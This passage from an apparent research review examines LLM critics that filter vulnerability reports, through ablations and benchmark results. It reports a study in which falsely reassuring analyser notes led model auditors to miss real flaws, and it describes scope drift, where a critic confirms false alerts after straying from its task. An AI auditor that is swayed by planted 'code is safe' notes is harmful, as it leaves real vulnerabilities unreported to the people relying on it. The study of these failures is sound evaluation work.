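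Rejecting a candidate can be harder than confirming one, because a critic needs only one way of triggering a flaw to confirm it but has to rule out every way to be certain that there is no flaw. Even if the critic refutes the generator's argument, the flaw could still exist for some other reason. *Antiproof* (2026) notes that finding exploitable flaws, like static analysis, is undecidable in general, so practical systems have to trade off recall, precision and cost. The same limit applies to a critic whenever its verdict depends on how the rest of the program behaves.

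Verdicts often depend on the rest of the program. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examines 151 vulnerable functions from widely used test sets and finds that all of them need context from outside the function to be identified with certainty. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2022-21723, where the faulty function appears only to read a character. The flaw exists because other code can move the reading position past the end of the data. A critic that saw only the function would have to guess. Hu and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat checking as a task confined to one function, although a named candidate still gives the critic a place to start.

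*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) offers better evidence that a specific claim helps. Liu and Gao gave eleven model configurations C and C++ functions with notes from a static analyser, some of which they had falsified, and collected 16,572 audits. When a note falsely claimed that a repaired function still lacked a safety check, the models often looked for the check and found it. These false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it.

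When models were given a false note that a vulnerable function already contained the missing check, detection fell by up to 19 percentage points. Models tend to examine claims that code is vulnerable, and a candidate is such a claim. But a critic may still reject a real flaw because of a false comment or analyser's note that the code is safe. Liu and Gao had a model verify each note in a separate call, then showed it the notes it had refuted. With falsely reassuring notes, this raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

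### The gap between generating and verifying

Models tend to judge answers better than they produce them, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The computational gap exists because some solutions, like a completed sudoku, are hard to produce but quick to check. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, and the aesthetic gap is the difference between creating work and appreciating it. A candidate vulnerability with a working proof of concept fits the computational kind fairly well. Without one, the critic can only assess an argument, and has no quick way to settle whether it is right.

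Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and more training usually closed the gap. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern when tested on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, but could do both with well-covered ones. If the same pattern holds for vulnerabilities, a critic would help most with half-familiar kinds of flaw and little with entirely new ones. This is a guess, since none of these experiments involved code.

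A yes-or-no verdict can also be right by chance. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models were right more often when judging the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems than when writing them. This is encouraging, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. In the example with 20 real candidates out of 100, a critic that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time, yet the audit would have no findings. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer.

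The critic's rates also depend on the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, had a false pass rate of 32% on wrong mathematics answers from a weak generator and 83% on those from a strong one. Weak models made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models built coherent solutions on an early mistake.

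This partly offsets the benefit of a better generator. A critic that kept 95% of true candidates and passed 32% of false ones would raise precision from 20% to 43%. If a stronger generator started at 50%, but the critic passed 83% of its false candidates while still keeping 95% of the true ones, filtering would raise precision only to 53%. Zhou and colleagues used models that are now old, and auditing differs from mathematics, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current critics. The direction of the effect is plausible for code, though, because a better generator will also write more convincing false reports.

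Iyengar finds that recalibration can remove some of the effect. With 16 of 19 reward models, which score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, more of the stronger generator's wrong answers passed a fixed cutoff. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the cutoff for each generator so that 90% of correct answers passed. A team could adjust a critic this way if it produces scores, like the one in GPTLens, but not if it only answers yes or no. With either kind, the team would need to measure the critic again after changing the generator.

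Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers retained more correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on hard problems they sometimes rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong. In one set of hard problems, this happened in 39% of the wrong rejections. For auditing, this suggests that a critic may be most likely to discard the subtle flaws that a wide search is meant to find. If so, the wide searches in the table above would recover fewer extra flaws than a constant 95% retention rate implies.

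### Models reviewing their own work

When the generator and critic are the same model, it isn't obvious why the critic should notice the generator's mistakes. Researchers study a related ability, intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cautions that gains made with outside feedback don't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. The same caution applies to audits in which the critic can run the code, because the results are outside feedback.

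Recent models correct some of their errors on review, but they also change some correct answers to wrong ones. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a simulator's error overturns a recommendation based on that simulator. On reviewing its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and introduced 10. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net improvement of only two.

Reviewing a choice doesn't reliably improve it. In *SciΠvot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose between an AI agent's research plan and a version corrected by a senior researcher. Letting the models reconsider did not consistently raise their accuracy, and longer thinking sometimes turned a right choice back into the wrong one. The benchmark deliberately uses cases where model responses disagree, so models would probably reverse their choices less often, in either direction,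 on ordinary tasks.

Liu and Gao saw something similar with code in a pilot on 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They asked a model to revisit its verdicts in light of its concerns, and it changed seven. Five of those changes turned correct verdicts on repaired code into false alarms.

A separate critic has some advantages over a model that reconsiders its own answer. It only has to accept or reject a candidate, not produce a better one. It also receives the candidate as someone else's claim, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models catch errors presented as someone else's but leave the same errors uncorrected in their own output. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models could repair an error when told where it was but couldn't locate it themselves. A candidate that names the function and the missing check tells the critic where to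 look, even if the same model wrote the candidate.

The model may also have knowledge that its first answer didn't use. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an internal confidence signal that predicts which errors a model can correct, even when its visible behaviour does not. A second call that asks the same model a fresh question could draw on that signal, but it can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots.

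*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critique does not become external evidence just because it comes from a separate model call. If the critic reads only what the generator read, it makes another inference from much the same record. It can still catch a careless mistake, such as an overlooked condition, but to settle a claim that depends on an unseen caller or a deployment setting, it has to read that code or configuration, or observe what the program does.

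## Experiments that remove the critic

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. For a two-model audit, the obvious ablation is to run the generator with and without the critic on the same code and compare precision and recall. Published ablations are rarely that simple, because the critic in a working system often has other jobs, such as finding extra bugs or repairing damaged reports, and switching it off removes those as well.

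### GPTLens on 13 contracts

Hu and colleagues' 2023 test of GPTLens is small and old, but it is unusually informative because it compares the critic with a perfect one. Each set-up had 39 trials, three on each of the 13 contracts. Each trial produced at most one answer and succeeded only if the function, the flaw and the reasoning all matched the CVE entry.

Some set-ups replaced the critic with a random pick or a perfect selector. The perfect selector used the answer key to choose the right answer whenever the auditors had listed it.

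| Set-up | Successful trials (of 39) | Contracts solved at least once (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, one answer | 13 | 5 |
| One auditor, three answers, random pick | 7 | 6 |
| One auditor, three answers, critic | 18 | 10 |
| One auditor, three answers, perfect selector | 25 | 10 |
| Two auditors, three answers each, critic | 23 | 9 |
| Two auditors, three answers each, perfect selector | 29 | 10 |

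The critic's picks succeeded in 18 trials, compared with 7 for random picks from the same kind of list. The critic did better on eight contracts and worse on none. A more realistic alternative is to ask the auditor for its single best answer. This succeeded in 13 trials, so one auditor with a critic was ahead by only five. (The counts for individual contracts add up to 12, so the published total of 13 may be off by one.) On three contracts, the auditor did slightly better alone than with the critic.

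With two auditors, the perfect selector succeeded in 29 trials and the critic in 23. If both worked from the same lists, as the counts suggest, then in six trials, about a fifth of the 29, the auditors had found the flaw but the critic ranked something else above it. With one auditor, the critic passed over 7 of 25 true findings. It ranked these findings lower rather than rejecting them, so a reader who looked at the top three answers might have recovered some. All six losses with two auditors came from four contracts, and on one of these the auditors found the flaw twice and the critic passed over it both times.

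In the other ten failures, the auditors never listed the flaw, so no critic could have helped. Nine of the ten came from three contracts that no set-up solved.

Hu and colleagues emphasise success rates of 76.9% and 59.0%, but no version of GPTLens achieved both. With one auditor and the critic, it solved 10 of 13 contracts (76.9%) at least once in three tries, but succeeded in only 46.2% of trials. With two auditors and the critic, it solved 69.2% of contracts at least once and succeeded in 23 of 39 trials (59.0%). The rate per trial is more useful, since someone auditing a new contract can't tell which of three runs got it right.

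Neither figure measures precision. Every contract had a known flaw and every trial produced at most one answer, so the test can't show how many false alarms the critic would let through on ordinary code.

### iAudit, whose critic stayed in

In *Combining Fine-tuning and LLM-based Agents for Intuitive Smart Contract Auditing with Justifications*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe iAudit, a system with a component named the Critic. They ran three ablations, none of which removed the Critic.

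iAudit has four parts. The Detector is an open model, CodeLlama-13b, that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. It judges each function under five differently worded prompts and takes the majority verdict. The Reasoner, a second fine-tuned model, then writes ten explanations for the verdict. The Ranker chooses the best explanation, and the Critic either accepts the choice, sends it back or asks for several explanations to be merged. These last two are both Mixtral 8x7B, working from prompts without any fine-tuning, and they go back and forth for at most five rounds.

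In iAudit, the Critic runs after the Detector's verdict and debates only the reason for it, so it can't clear a function that the Detector has wrongly flagged. iAudit's main result, an F1 score of 91.21%, therefore measures the Detector alone. F1 combines precision (here 93.16%) and recall (here 89.34%). About half of the 709 test functions were vulnerable, which makes high precision much easier to reach than on real software.

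The ablations mostly concern the Detector:

- When one model had to give both the verdict and the explanation, F1 fell to 84.33% even after Ma and colleagues added training examples that contained only verdicts. They think that the long explanations took up most of the training signal. This supports splitting the work between fine-tuned models, but the reason doesn't apply to models that only receive prompts.
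- Training with one prompt instead of five reduced F1 to 82.78%. After training with all five, the majority vote itself added almost nothing, since the best single prompt scored 90.98%.
- Telling the Detector which other functions call the one under review, and which ones it calls, lowered F1 slightly, to 90.11%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the extra material sometimes distracted the model.

The Critic may have improved the explanations. With GPT-4 as judge, 37.99% of iAudit's final explanations matched the true cause, compared with 24.13% of GPT-4's own. Ma and colleagues don't report the match rate for an explanation picked at random from the Reasoner's ten, so we can't tell how much of that lead came from the Ranker and Critic. Most of iAudit's explanations were still wrong, and a developer who gets the right verdict with the wrong reason has yet to find the flaw.

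Combining several models without a critic can raise recall but produce many false positives. *MultiVer* (2026) tests a group of agents that flags code if any member flags it. On 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 repaired ones, recall rose from 65.7% with the security agent alone to 82.7% with the whole group. But the group also flagged 85.0% of the repaired samples, which works out to a precision of about 49%, no better than flagging all 202 samples.

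### RFCAudit and self-criticism

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed a critic in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*. Their agent, RFCAudit (also called RFCScan), checks whether network software follows its published specification, called an RFC. It looks for any departure from the specification, and many of these are bugs that an attacker couldn't exploit.

RFCAudit works through the specification one section at a time. It uses summaries of the code to find the relevant functions, looks for mismatches between the code and the specification, and fetches more code if the evidence is inconclusive. When it finds a possible bug, the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rechecks the specification, the code and its earlier reasoning, then confirms or discards the report.

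On six protocol implementations, the complete system produced 83 reports, of which 68 were correct and described 47 distinct bugs. Without self-criticism, the share of false reports rose from 18.1% to 64.3%, and the number of distinct bugs fell to 44. Self-criticism increased by about eightfold the odds that a report was correct.

| Protocol | Precision with self-criticism | Precision without | Bugs with self-criticism | Bugs without |
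|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babel | 75.0% | 33.3% | 10 | 13 |
| BFD | 93.3% | 67.9% | 14 | 15 |
| NHRP | 83.3% | 20.4% | 10 | 7 |
| RIPng | 66.7% | 5.9% | 2 | 1 |
| DHCP | 66.7% | 30.0% | 4 | 4 |
| IGMP | 80.0% | 29.6% | 7 | 4 |
| All six | 81.9% | 35.7% | 47 | 44 |

Precision improved on every protocol, which is hard to attribute to chance. The bug counts are less reassuring than the totals suggest, because self-criticism was associated with seven more bugs on three protocols and four fewer on two others.

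A critic that only keeps or rejects candidates can't add bugs, so something else produced the seven extra ones. Zheng and colleagues mention that the review can uncover bugs the first pass missed, so it is partly a second search. The four bugs missing on Babel and BFD, one in seven of those found there without the critic, are what one would expect if it wrongly rejects some real bugs. Some of these differences may also be chance variation between runs. The rise from 44 to 47 bugs therefore doesn't establish that the filtering rejected no real ones.

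In two other ablations, RFCAudit found only 26 bugs at a precision of 51.4% without the code summaries, and 35 bugs at a precision of 44.7% without the ability to fetch more code. Removing self-criticism lowered precision more than either of these changes, but it had the smallest effect on the number of bugs found.

Zheng and colleagues also tried something close to the main alternative to a critic, a stricter generator. They gave GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant, the same specifications and told it to report only bugs that it was 100% confident about. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it still produced 538 reports, and only 19.9% of a checked sample were right. With GPT-4o it produced 1,315, with a precision of 11.4%. Asking these models to be certain didn't make them selective. Copilot differs from RFCAudit in many other ways, though, so the gap between them isn't all due to the critic.

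Two of the researchers judged which reports were correct. By the time they wrote the paper, developers had confirmed or fixed 20 of the 47 bugs, and every report that developers answered was correct.

### A pre-registered ablation

Researchers who build a system, choose how to measure it and judge the results have many chances to favour the answer they hope for. Pre-registration removes some of these chances by fixing the hypotheses, the number of runs and the statistical tests before the experiment starts. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, used pre-registration in September 2026 to test a critic in an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in running web applications. The agent mainly probes the application from outside, so its task is closely related to code auditing but not the same.

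The agent proposes findings, and a second model, the verifier, compares each one with the evidence the agent has captured. Code with fixed rules then enforces the verdict and controls how severe a finding may be. Moutesidis calls the verifier and this code together a verifier-and-acceptance stage. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

#### A pilot that fell apart

The pre-registered study followed a pilot with five versions of the system and three runs of each. In the pilot, every run of the full version scored above every run without the stage, and Moutesidis at first called the comparison clean. A hostile review by a language model pointed out that five versions make ten possible pairs. With only three runs of each version, chance alone would produce about one such perfect separation among those pairs.

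The marking was also flawed because the model that judged the findings received only a summary of each one. It marked findings as false when their evidence was stored elsewhere, which for a while made the full version look like the worst of the five. Moutesidis published these mistakes and discarded the pilot's precision figures. Other small ablations may contain similar mistakes if nobody checked them as carefully.

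#### Twenty runs with and without the stage

The main study compared ten runs with the critic stage and ten without it, in an order randomized beforehand. Each run started from scratch on the same deliberately vulnerable training application. A separate model session judged the findings with no indication of which version had produced them.

| Median per run | With the stage | Without the stage | p-value |
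|---|---|---|---|
| Findings suppressed before the report | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Findings reported | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Precision, judged blind | 47.1% | 35.3% | 0.0087 |
| Recall on a list of 20 known flaws | 25% | 20% | 0.158 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the stage had no effect. The drop in precision without the stage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups still overlapped, since the worst run with the stage had a precision of 29.4% and the best run without it had 47.6%.

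Filtering explains only part of the improvement. Runs without the stage reported an average of about 17.5 findings, of which roughly six were true. Removing two false ones would have raised precision to about 40%, but the observed precision was 47%. The rest of the improvement may be luck, but the stage can also repair findings. In one run without it, another rule wrongly marked a genuine finding as false, and nothing could restore it. The agent may also have behaved differently because its instructions stated whether the stage was on.

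#### Why p = 0.158 does not mean equal recall

The p-value of 0.158 for recall means that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in six if the stage had no effect. That is too often to conclude that the stage changed recall, but it isn't evidence that recall stayed the same, because a small experiment will often fail to detect a difference that exists.

To show that a critic does no serious harm to recall, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest acceptable loss, called the non-inferiority margin, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger loss. Moutesidis set no margin for this study and says it doesn't establish equivalence.

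The measurement was also coarse. The medians of 25% and 20% correspond to five and four flaws from the list, a difference of one flaw. The list included one flaw twice and left out many others in the application. If the verifier had rejected a true finding that wasn't on the list, recall would not have changed.

#### Separating the model from the rules

The main study switched off the verifier and the rules together, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. Moutesidis did a further 40 pre-registered runs with the verifier only, the rules only, both or neither, on the same application and a second one. The second application was uninformative about precision, which was close to 100% in every set-up.

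| Set-up | Median precision, first application | Retention rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.0% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| Rules only | 31.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Verifier only | 44.4% | 98.9% | 82.5% |
| Both | 50.0% | 93.8% | 77.4% |

The verifier model suppressed 29 findings across the runs that used it, while the acceptance rules suppressed none in any run. A few losses in the table come from simpler checks that were always on. The acceptance rules may still be useful because they keep records and limit how far a model can exaggerate severity.

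This study also measured how many true findings the filter discarded. Moutesidis had set a standard in advance that the full stage should keep at least 90% of true findings, with 95% confidence. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but with so few findings the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 87.5%, so the stage failed the test. One of the five lost findings was discarded because the software had redacted sensitive details in the evidence, including the part that the verifier was required to quote.

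Recall against the list of known flaws was identical in all four set-ups. This time Moutesidis had set a margin of one flaw either way, and the result fell within it. But the median run on the first application found only three of the 19 distinct flaws on the list, so the stage could have lost a third of the flaws found and stayed within the margin. The retention rate is better evidence, and it shows a small loss.

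The false pass rate is more disappointing, since more than three quarters of the false candidates got through the full stage. A critic with these rates multiplies the odds that a finding is real by only 1.2, which would raise precision from 40% to about 45%. RFCAudit's self-criticism helped far more, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on the critic and the task.

Humans have not yet checked any of the precision and retention figures, though a check is planned. The judges were Claude models, like the agent, and could share its mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case of shared error, in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

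### RepoAudit, tested by its developers and by others

*RepoAudit* (2025) describes an agent that looks for three kinds of memory error by following a value from function to function. For example, it may follow a null pointer to a place where the program tries to use it. To validate a claimed route, ordinary code first checks that the steps occur in a possible order. A model then checks whether the conditions along the route contradict one another, in which case the program could never take it.

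RepoAudit's developers ran it on 15 projects with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counted 40 true positives and 11 false positives, a precision of 78.43%. Without the validators, false positives rose from 11 to 38. If true positives stayed at 40, precision fell to about 51%. A further test on nine projects gave a precision of 85.71%, but more than four fifths of the true positives came from two of them, libuv and memcached.

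In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) independently tested RepoAudit alongside other specialised tools, conventional analysers and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They first measured how many of 265 known vulnerabilities (110 in C and C++, 155 in Java) each tool could find. They then ran the tools on 24 live projects and judged a sample of 6,442 warnings. RepoAudit handles only C and C++, so the table covers only those languages.

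| Tool and model | Known flaws found (of 110) | Warnings on nine live projects | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 489 | 92.77% |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 2 | 453 | 95.41% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66 | 22 | 9.09% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 54 | 74.07% |

On the Java projects, Codex had a false discovery rate of 31.82% and Claude Code had one of 81.82%. Claude Code found 127 of the known Java flaws, and Codex found 99.

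RepoAudit's false discovery rate was about 22% in its developers' main test and 93% in the independent test by Li and colleagues, which used the same model family. The developers built their test around bugs that earlier tools had reported, in projects where those tools had worked. Li and colleagues chose different code and a separate set of known flaws, so they could see both how the tool behaved on unfamiliar projects and how many of those flaws it missed. An ablation by a system's own developers can show that a part helps under their conditions, but not that the whole system will be precise elsewhere.

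More than 90% of the sampled warnings came from two projects, bitlbee and gpac, and concerned one type of error, so the 93% isn't a reliable estimate of RepoAudit's rate on all software either.

The independent test also doesn't prove that the validators were useless, because Li and colleagues never ran RepoAudit without them. In the developers' ablation, the validators let through 11 of 38 false positives, or 29%. If they let through the same share in the independent test, where 30 sampled warnings were true and 385 false, RepoAudit would have started with about 1,330 false candidates for those 30 true ones, a precision of 2%. The validators would then have raised precision to 7%, which is a real improvement but still too low for anyone to want to read the output.

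Li and colleagues attributed 59% of the false alarms to RepoAudit treating harmless code as a dangerous starting or end point. The validators check the route between the two points, so they are poorly suited to catching these errors and can miss most of the false alarms even when they check the route well. Errors about the route caused 15% of the false alarms. With GPT-5.4, that share fell to 8%, while the share caused by errors about the points rose to 75%.

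The generator was the main source of missed vulnerabilities. By default, RepoAudit recognises only common functions for reserving and releasing memory, and many projects use custom ones. When Li and colleagues supplied the names of these custom functions, RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found 24 of 50 known memory leaks, up from none.

#### General agents without a purpose-built critic

Codex's results suggest that a system can be precise without a dedicated critic. Li and colleagues gave it no specialised auditing pipeline, and only 2 of its 22 warnings on the live C and C++ projects were false. Codex made about 32 tool calls, such as searches and file reads, for each warning it reported, compared with 21 for Claude Code. Li and colleagues think this extra work helps explain Codex's lower false discovery rate. They found that Claude Code often reported suspicious code before fully checking the route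 to it.

Codex may have done more of the critic's work before reporting anything. This seems to have made it miss more vulnerabilities, since it found 165 of the 265 known ones and Claude Code found 192. But the two agents used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking more carefully.

Another problem is that Li and colleagues used Codex to judge the warnings, including its own. They checked 621 of these judgments by hand and found 94.36% of them correct. The check covered up to five warnings judged true and five judged false for each tool on each project. Codex never reported more than six warnings on one project, so the check should have included nearly all of them. Its low false discovery rate is therefore probably not a result of judging its own warnings, although the rate is based on very few of them.

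Better instructions for the generator can also do some of a critic's work. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) use a single prompt to ask a model what the programmer assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable and when it would fail. Their tool, CREED, correctly explained the flaws in 39 of 50 recent CVE entries, and its recall was 10 percentage points higher than that of the best competing tool. It also produced fewer findings for each known flaw it explained, 7.9 compared with 11.3.

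Liu and Böhme report findings per known flaw because they could not calculate precision automatically. Many findings that matched no CVE entry looked reasonable to them. The same problem affects any ablation that scores findings against a list of known flaws. When a critic removes an unlisted finding, the score improves whether or not the finding was real.

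## Tests of the critic by itself

Researchers can also test a critic without a generator by giving it findings that people have already judged real or false. Most of these tests use alerts from static analysers, which are plentiful and come in a standard format. The critic receives the alerts without the labels, and researchers then compare its verdicts with the labels to calculate its retention rate and false pass rate. Unlike most ablations, these tests reveal every real finding the critic rejects.

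The results may not carry over to candidates from a language model. An analyser's alert gives a rule and a line of code, sometimes with the path the data takes, but no argument that the code is vulnerable. A model's candidate usually comes with a fluent explanation, and Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, also caution that superficial text can sway a model acting as a judge.

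Analysers and models make different mistakes, too. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a small Java program that stores a visitor's text under one key and a fixed value under another, then builds a system command from the fixed value. CodeQL (GitHub's analyser) and Semgrep both report that the visitor could alter the command, because they don't track which key the program reads. A capable model can track this in a dozen lines of code, so it probably wouldn't report a vulnerability. The false candidates that a model does report have already misled one model, so a critic built on a similar model may find them harder to reject.

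### Recent alerts from C and C++ projects

Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on five open source C and C++ projects and randomly sampled 50 of the 804 eligible alerts. Two people labelled the sample. They initially agreed on 43 alerts and, after discussion, classed 28 as real and 22 as false. The critic was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. Xiong and Zhang had chosen the project versions because of particular flaws, which were fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the fixes.

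In one set-up, the model judged each alert from a single prompt. In another, it used SWE-agent, software that lets a model search a repository, open files and run small calculations over several turns. With SWE-agent, the model identified 95.5% of the false alarms with 95.5% precision, compared with 36.4% of the false alarms from a single prompt.

That precision is the share of the agent's dismissals that were correct, 21 of 22. The agent kept 27 of the 28 real alerts, a retention rate of 96%, and only one false alert, so precision among the remaining alerts rose from 56% to 96%. The single prompt also kept 27 real alerts but left 14 false ones, for a precision of 66%.

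Xiong and Zhang also removed abilities from the agent and added material to the single prompt. In the table, an alert counts as kept unless the critic dismissed it.

| Critic | False alerts dismissed (of 22) | Real alerts dismissed (of 28) | Precision of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 21 | 1 | 96% |
| Agent without configuration files | 21 | 0 | 97% |
| Agent without tools for checking its reasoning | 20 | 3 | 93% |
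| Agent without access to other source files | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| Agent with only one turn | 9 | 1 | 68% |
| Single prompt | 8 | 1 | 66% |
| Single prompt with related code added | 12 | 2 | 72% |
| Single prompt with the files the agent had opened | 8 | 1 | 66% |
| Single prompt worded like an earlier system, LLM4SA | 17 | 9 | 79% |

The agent needed other files and more than one turn to do well. When Xiong and Zhang confined it to one file, it answered "unknown" on 26 alerts that it had otherwise judged correctly. Putting the files it had opened into a single prompt made no difference, so its advantage didn't come from seeing more code alone. Xiong and Zhang attribute the advantage to gathering evidence step by step.

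The LLM4SA wording more than doubled the number of false alarms that the single prompt dismissed, but it also made the model discard nine real alerts instead of one. A team that measured only precision would have counted this change as an improvement.

The 96% is less impressive given the kinds of alerts in the sample. At least 12 of the 22 false alerts were for unused variables, which the agent could refute by finding a line that used the variable. Other rules in the sample flag dead code and suspicious comments, so even a correct alert may not identify an exploitable vulnerability. The sample is also small, so the true retention rate could plausibly be as low as 82%, and the false pass rate as high as 23%.

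### The same kind of critic on Java alerts

Results were worse on Xiong and Zhang's second sample, which suggests that the earlier results may have been lucky or the first sample easier. For the second sample, they took 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, 19 of them real and 31 false. They compared three models, each with a single prompt and with several agent frameworks, including OpenHands, which gives a model an editor and a terminal. The table shows some of these combinations. The totals vary because some combinations lack results for a few alerts.

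| Model | Set-up | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts dismissed | Precision of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single prompt | 19 of 31 | 5 of 19 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | Single prompt | 24 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 60% |
| DeepSeek Chat | OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 50% |
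| DeepSeek Chat | Single prompt | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 | 44% |

Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, which did very well on C and C++, dismissed only 64% of the false alarms here and also dismissed about a quarter of the real alerts.

GPT-5 with OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest share in the test, but it discarded two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek with OpenHands discarded none but identified only 38.7% of the false alarms. GPT-5 would leave a reviewer with 8 alerts, 6 of them real, and DeepSeek would leave 38, 19 of them real. Even at Ellis's figure of an hour per false alarm, a reviewer using DeepSeek would spend only about two more working days ruling out the 17 extra false alarms, and would gain 13 real vulnerabilities. Most security teams should prefer DeepSeek's result, although its precision is much lower.

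DeepSeek was far less likely to dismiss alerts with OpenHands than with the single prompt, but GPT-5 was not. A harness that keeps one model from dismissing real findings may not do the same for another. All three models date from 2025, and one researcher labelled 48 of the 50 alerts, so the figures for individual combinations are rough.

### Which real flaws the critic discards

To count wrongly dismissed flaws in a larger sample, Xiong and Zhang used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, some with planted flaws and others that are harmless lookalikes. Before filtering, at least one of four analysers flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent reduced this to 6.3%, compared with 23.0% for a single prompt. On the vulnerable programs, it wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 flaws and retained the other 78%.

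The average conceals an enormous difference between types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Share of real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (a page runs an attacker's script) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection (input changes a database query) | 1.1% |
| Command injection (input changes a system command) | 2.4% |
| Cookie sent without the secure setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation (the program mixes trusted and untrusted data) | 77.1% |
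| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

For injection flaws, the critic can trace a visitor's input through the code to a dangerous operation. Identifying the other flaws depends more on knowing which algorithms are too weak or judging how much protection the program needs. Xiong and Zhang say the agent may dismiss such alerts as advice on good practice, or assume safeguards that don't exist. Some of the lost reports arguably reflect disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability, since an outdated hash function in a toy program harms nobody. But a team that wanted reports of weak hashing would still have lost most of them.

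The agent also sometimes confirmed a false alert because it had noticed another problem nearby. In every failed weak-encryption case that Xiong and Zhang examined, the program also showed visitors its internal error messages. The agent treated this separate weakness as confirmation of the encryption alert.

DeepSeek did worse with the SWE-agent framework than with a single prompt because it often confirmed a false alert after noticing some other problem in the code. Among 1,303 false alerts, Xiong and Zhang found 145 that DeepSeek correctly dismissed from a single prompt but confirmed when it used SWE-agent. Its reasons included missing cookie settings and poor error handling. They call this scope drift, because the model had gone from checking an alert to looking for vulnerabilities. This gives some experimental support to Cloudflare's rule that a critic may not file its own findings, although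 the study did not test the rule itself.

### Alarms from Tencent's own code

Open source projects and teaching examples may not resemble a company's private code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 alarms that Tencent's in-house analyser had raised in the company's advertising software. Reviewers at Tencent had found 105 real and 328 false. Each alarm concerned one of three errors: using a pointer that points nowhere, reading or writing past the end of an array, or dividing by zero. Only some of these bugs would be vulnerabilities.

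The team compared plain prompts with two systems that combine a model with static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model hundreds of lines of code around the suspect operation. In LLM4PFA, static analysis identifies the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the error, and the model checks whether they can all hold at once.

| Critic | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed | Precision of the rest |
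|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, GPT-4o | 66% | 45% | 28% |
| Basic prompt, Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 26% | 26% |
| Prompt with worked examples, Claude Opus 4 | 74% | 72% | 46% |
| LLM4SA, DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 92% | 77% |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 75% | 98% | 93% |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 94% | 83% |

Without a filter, precision would have been 24%, and the basic prompts barely improved on that. Claude Opus 4 with a basic prompt raised precision by two percentage points but discarded 17% of the real bugs. The same model was a useful critic when used with LLM4PFA, which suggests that much of the model's difficulty was in working out what to check.

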